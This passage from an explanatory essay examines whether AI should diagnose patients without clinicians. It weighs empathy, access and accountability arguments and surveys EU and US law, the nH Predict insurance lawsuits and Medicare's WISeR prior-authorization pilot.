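3. Therefore, AI cannot give these patients what they need.

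According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), which cites their work, the argument applies especially to mental health therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, where patients must sense that the carer is "genuinely motivated to help". It seems to apply at least as strongly to telling someone that they are dying. *Why care resists coding* likewise argues that software can reproduce the outward signs of empathy without its moral basis.

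Whether AI fails this test depends on how we define empathy. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides it into recognizing another person's emotions, sharing them, and caring enough to act. It expects AI to recognize emotions well but says current systems lack the other two abilities. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* instead argues that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do. Patients in the PALL-AI trial preferred the AI's messages to those of physicians. *In praise of empathic AI* adds that people tire of showing empathy and tend to avoid it, especially with strangers. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object to judging the potential of artificial empathy by today's systems.

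The dispute about feelings may matter less than it seems. The doctor on the screen in Fremont was human and may well have felt sorry for Ernest Quintana, but Quintana's family still thought the delivery lacked compassion. Someone in the room could have moved to his better ear, noticed when he stopped following, called his wife and come back an hour later. Software connected to a clinic could do some of this, such as calling his wife, but it couldn't sit with him.

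A nurse could have done all of it without making the diagnosis. There is only weak evidence that delivering a diagnosis coldly causes lasting psychological harm, so this argument rests mostly on the view that nobody should have to face such news alone, which is reasonable to believe without evidence from a trial.

### People with no clinician to ask

A rule that a clinician must approve every diagnosis protects only people who can see a clinician. For those who can't, the choice may be between software and no diagnosis. If the software is accurate enough to help them, the rule makes them worse off. The ACCESS trial gives some support to this argument because far more young people completed an eye examination when AI could do it at their diabetes clinic.

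One objection is that people usually have some alternative to AI, and Bean's participants did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources. Another concerns fairness. Emanuel and colleagues report that Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician, expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class" and the best care to come from doctors using AI. They disagree because they expect AI alone to be better than doctors using it. Both views could be partly right, since patients without a doctor might get the more accurate diagnosis but have nobody to help them live with it. A government that allowed AI-only care where clinicians are scarce might also feel less pressure to train and pay more of them.

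A health service could meet both concerns by letting the software give its result immediately and having a nurse phone the patient soon after. One nurse working by phone can cover a much larger area than a clinic. Payment rules would also have to change, because, according to the medical reference service epocrates, US reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician.

### If AI becomes reliably more accurate

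Suppose AI becomes clearly better than doctors at diagnosis and prognosis, in ordinary clinics and for all kinds of patients. The table shows how that would affect each argument.

| Argument | Effect of a more accurate AI | What it would still call for |
|---|---|---|
| A less accurate decision costs lives | Stronger | No routine human veto over diagnoses |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Survives, because rare mistakes still need an answer | A person who knows the case and can account for it |
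| The overseer takes the blame without control | Stronger, because overruling the AI is more often a mistake | Hospitals and manufacturers that answer for the software |
| Oversight rules excuse flawed systems | Weaker, because the system has fewer flaws | Evidence that any required check works |
| Treatment depends on the patient's values | Survives, because a correct prognosis doesn't reveal what the patient wants | A patient who decides and someone who asks |
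| Patients need reasons | Weaker for how the AI reached its answer, unchanged for what the answer means | Someone who can explain, and a way to contest mistakes |
| Grave news calls for company | Survives | A person who stays, whether or not they made the diagnosis |
| Some people have no clinician | Stronger | Results without delay and human follow-up where possible |

The common argument for keeping a human in the loop, that doctors will catch the machine's mistakes, holds up least well. The stronger arguments mostly require a person to explain the diagnosis, support the patient and answer for what happens, but not to make the diagnosis.

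Parsons and Rodman would object that a clinician who merely explains someone else's decision doesn't own it. This is a strong objection because a hospital could easily turn the explainer into another moral crumple zone. One solution is to divide responsibility according to who controls what. The manufacturer would be responsible for errors in the software, and the hospital for choosing and monitoring it. The clinician would be responsible for telling the AI about relevant facts missing from the record, asking what the patient wanted, explaining the options honestly and arranging the next steps. A clinician can reason about all these tasks and has a stake in them.

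Responsibility won't always be easy to divide. If a patient dies after an AI misjudged a symptom that the doctor had described vaguely, both the AI and the doctor contributed, and someone will have to decide how much each is to blame.

### Choosing between chemotherapy and comfort care

Suppose a 71-year-old shopkeeper has lung cancer that has grown despite treatment. An AI with a better record than oncologists estimates that with more chemotherapy, she would live for about seven months and feel well enough to work for two of them. With comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to slow the disease, it estimates that she would live for about five months and feel well enough to work for three. Chemotherapy would therefore give her about two more months of life but one less month in her shop. These numbers are invented.

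Those who want a doctor to remain in charge can point to how a good oncologist would treat a patient for whom the guideline favors chemotherapy. The oncologist asks the patient what she most wants to do and learns that she hopes to train her son to run the shop. The oncologist recommends comfort care, records why, and sees her again two weeks later in case she has changed her mind. If her son later asks why she didn't have chemotherapy, someone can tell him.

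But the oncologist might also distrust the AI's estimate and tell her she probably has well over a year. She then chooses chemotherapy because she thinks there will be time for the shop afterwards, and spends most of her remaining good weeks recovering from treatment. A human made the decision, and she is worse off for it. Emanuel and colleagues want to prevent this kind of harm.

With AI alone, she gets the better estimate. The AI could also ask about her plans and work out that comfort care suits them. But suppose she types late one night that she wants every possible treatment, because she is frightened and hasn't told her son how ill she is. An accommodating AI might help her book chemotherapy, whereas a nurse who knew her might ask what had happened that evening and suggest talking to her son before deciding.

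The better arrangement combines parts of both positions. The AI's estimate stands unless the oncologist knows a specific fact it doesn't include, such as a new kidney problem. The oncologist or a nurse explains what the numbers mean, asks about the shop and stays in touch. The shopkeeper then decides, and if she still wants chemotherapy, she should have it, even though the oncologist agrees with the AI's assessment that it conflicts with her plans.

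The answer changes if the hospital refuses to give the shopkeeper chemotherapy because the AI predicts too little benefit. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that in such disputes AI could protect patients by making doctors' prognoses more reliable, and could help both sides see where they disagree. But the hospital is now using its power against her wishes, which is the situation Vredenburgh's argument addresses. She needs to know what rule the hospital applied and how to challenge it. She also needs to be able to appeal to someone who can change the decision, not only explain it, because whether two extra months justify the treatment is a value judgment that a more accurate survival prediction can't settle for her.

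## Do patients have a legal right to a human decision or explanation?

If a hospital in the European Union refused the shopkeeper chemotherapy because of an AI's prediction, she might have a legal right to an explanation and to have a person reconsider the decision. Her claim to both would be strongest if no person had taken part in the decision. Patients in the United States have no general right to either. Federal and state rules require a person to take part at particular points, mostly when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

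### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects.

The ban has three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must still be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Automated decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European clinic would probably need one or the other to let software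 like IDx-DR tell patients they could wait a year for their next eye examination.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant information. AI diagnoses would therefore still count as solely automated if a doctor approved them without reading them, but not if the doctor read the record and sometimes disagreed.

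People subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice ruled that this requires a clear explanation of how the person's data led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

### When a score counts as a decision

The court first interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The German credit agency SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders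 made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A credit score can meet all three conditions if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

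The CJEU was worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

A similar gap could arise if a hospital bought survival scores from an outside company and its doctors refused a transplant to nearly everyone with a low score. A patient could argue that the score was the real decision, even though a doctor had signed the refusal. The argument would be much weaker for a score that doctors often ignore, as the kidney specialists in Berlin did.

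The ruling was about credit, however, and a court might treat a doctor who has examined the patient differently from a bank that follows a score. The patient would also need to show how often doctors depart from the score, and usually only the hospital would have those figures.

### How a doctor's signature can weaken the patient's claim

Most medical AI stays outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) identifies the paradox that human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

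Her example is a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and highlights the parts of the scan that mattered most. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realizes that she doesn't know. If the software had issued the result alone, the patient could have demanded information about its logic. Once the radiologist signs the report, it is doubtful that the patient still has that right, even if the radiologist simply accepted the software's answer and formed no opinion of her own.

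Patients may lose a legal claim to learn how the software reached its answer, but European doctors must still tell them about their illness and treatment options, whatever software they use. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then ask patients about these points to check whether they had understood.

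### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Other medical AI systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health services.

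| Article | Main duty | Medical AI covered | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: human oversight | Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | Devices and listed uses | August 2, 2028 for devices; December 2, 2027 for listed uses |
| 26: duties of users such as hospitals | Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must monitor the system | Devices and listed uses | The same dates |
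| 86: explanation | Hospitals must explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone, if that person thinks it harms their health, safety or rights | Listed uses only | Originally August 2, 2026, but now uncertain in practice |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026. It postpones the duties on high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. The postponement does not appear to cover Article 86 directly, because that article is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed. A hospital could therefore argue that it does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

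Article 86 avoids the paradox because it applies when a person makes a decision based on an AI's output, but it leaves out most diagnostic software. Ankolekar describes the duty to explain as covering high-risk systems in general, which is broader than the article. Her patient with the lung nodule would probably have no claim under it, because software that reads scans is high-risk as a medical device and is not on the list of systems the article covers. A patient whom an AI had ranked as less urgent in an emergency department would have a better claim. Article 26, which requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, has the same limit.

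### California's two laws

California has one law about who decides and another about what patients are told, both in force since January 2025. The first, SB 1120, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that treatment isn't necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

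SB 1120 also regulates the software insurers use. The software must not discriminate or base its conclusions solely on data about groups of people, and state regulators must be able to inspect it. Insurers must review its performance periodically. But the law governs what insurers pay for, so it would not stop a hospital from letting an AI make a diagnosis.

The second law, AB 3030, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic or hospital produces with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout an online chat, and be given at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

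California's disclosure requirement also exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. If a California clinic used a system like Google's g-AMIE, which drafts messages for a physician to approve, a patient could read a cancer diagnosis written mostly by an AI without learning that an AI had been involved. As under Article 22, the clinician's review removes one of the patient's protections. This is easier to defend in California's case, because a physician who has actually read the message can correct it. But the law does not require anyone to measure how carefully clinicians read, or require clinicians to be available when the patient opens the message.

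### Newer state laws and the FDA

Texas has gone further on disclosure. Since September 2025, Texas clinicians who use AI to help with a diagnosis must tell their patients and review the records the AI creates. A broader state law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment, normally before or on the day the treatment starts. Both laws apply even if a clinician has checked the AI's output.

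Arizona followed California on insurance. Since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must personally review any denial based on medical necessity, use independent judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This addresses automation bias more directly than requiring only a signature, although an outsider would find it hard to prove what a director relied on.

The FDA, by contrast, regulates products rather than patients' rights. The Cures Act exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and let that person independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify.

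In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version expected software to offer a range of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Seeing only one answer may make it harder for a clinician to think of another, but adding poor alternatives wouldn't help much.

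Federal device law does not require a human decision, as the FDA's authorization of IDx-DR shows. The exemption protects a clinician's ability to check the software, but it does not entitle the patient to hear the reasons for a result or to have a person present when it arrives.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

A right to a human decision is of little use if patients can't establish whether a human made it. That is the central dispute in a federal lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The families of two deceased patients with Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage, filed the case in Minnesota in 2023. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to wrongly deny care after a hospital stay, overriding the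 patients' physicians.

The company denies this. Its Optum division said in a statement to Becker's that the tool helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need, and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealthcare says its medical directors make those decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

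Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director could sign every denial and still follow the tool nearly every time, as banks followed SCHUFA's scores. The plaintiffs would need the company's internal records to show this.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' arguments but let part of the case continue. The remaining question is whether the denials broke the terms of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). In that order, issued in March, the court told UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents requested in six of seven categories.

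A verdict is a long way off. In the *Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, and set deadlines into spring 2027 for arguments over whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. In August 2026, the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to amend its defense (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Patients also sued another insurer, Humana, in 2023 over its use of nH Predict.

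### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating someone. That changed in January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under a six-year pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to help judge whether Medicare should pay for treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee operations. State laws on insurers, such as Arizona's, do not apply to this federal program.

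The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the procedure in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

1. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records. A doctor who skips this step faces a review before Medicare pays the bill.
2. The company's software may approve the request without a person.
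3. If the software does not approve it, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the company can refuse.
4. The company notifies the doctor and the patient, normally within three days.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.
6. The patient can formally appeal only after receiving the treatment and having Medicare refuse the claim.

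Requiring a human therefore protects patients from wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. That makes sense if the main danger is losing necessary care, but it fits less well with the pilot's other aim of sparing patients procedures that could hurt them.

*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Tom Knowles, BBC Science Focus, August 2026) describes how this looked to one patient, Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle whose narrowed spine makes standing painful. His doctors requested approval for a steroid injection three times, adding documents after the first refusal, and each request was denied. After the third denial, he learned that AI was involved. "It's not even another person at the other end?" he recalled thinking. He eventually offered to pay for the injection himself, which might cost $600.

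The article reports that AI made the decision, but the rules required a clinician to review all three denials. Either one did and Magnuson never knew, or Virtix, which handles requests in Washington, broke the rules. Jeremy Friese, who runs the company that handles requests in Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that its AI "can only be used to say yes" and that a nurse or doctor looks at everything else, but he was speaking only about his own company.

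### Denials, delays and pay

Government records suggest that some companies struggled with duties much simpler than careful review. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (November 2026) that CMS had warned four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Arizona's had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems.

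The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued to obtain many of these records, found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix had refused more than it approved. These totals can't show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS chose procedures that it believed doctors overuse. At one surgical practice in Washington, the staff member who submits requests told BBC Science Focus that every denial the practice had challenged was overturned. That record is worrying, but it comes from one practice, which may have challenged only its strongest cases.

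The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for a procedure. CMS argues that its safeguards remove the incentive to refuse good requests. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS audits decisions, lowers payments for poor accuracy, can expel a company with many errors, and takes back the payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds.

Two of these safeguards look weak. EFF found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. Appeals can start only after treatment, so a patient who gives up on the procedure can never appeal, and the company could keep its share of the savings unless an audit caught the mistake. Poorer patients would be the least likely to trigger the penalty, because they are less able to risk having to pay the bill.

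Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that were once completed in about two. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The pilot is still running as of early December 2026, but the temporary law that funds it expires on December 11, which gives Congress another chance to stop it.

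### A reviewer the patient never meets

Under WISeR, CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review each refusal, but the clinician doesn't have to examine the patient or speak to them. The review is a real check if the clinician reads the whole record and can freely approve the request, but not if they glance at the software's summary and sign. The letter would be the same in either case.

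CMS could tell them apart by publishing how often reviewers approve requests that the software did not approve, and how long they spend on each case. A very low approval rate might reflect careless reviewing, but it might also mean that the software is good at picking out weak requests. To check for carelessness, CMS could give reviewers some valid requests that the software had wrongly held back and count how many they approve. Researchers in Lahore used a similar method when they planted errors to test physicians.

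Magnuson was clearly dissatisfied, but he was also in pain, tired of waiting and facing a bill, so a refusal from a named doctor might have angered him nearly as much. A person could have helped him most by telling him what the request lacked and changing the answer once his doctors supplied it. Under WISeR, the doctor can have that conversation, but the patient has to hear about it secondhand, which is difficult if the decision letter is blank.

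CMS could fix part of this cheaply by requiring every refusal to state the reviewer's reasons in plain language and give a phone number for someone who can explain them. California similarly requires a human contact on AI-written messages. A patient who called would still have no right to a different decision, but would know what to ask their doctor to send.
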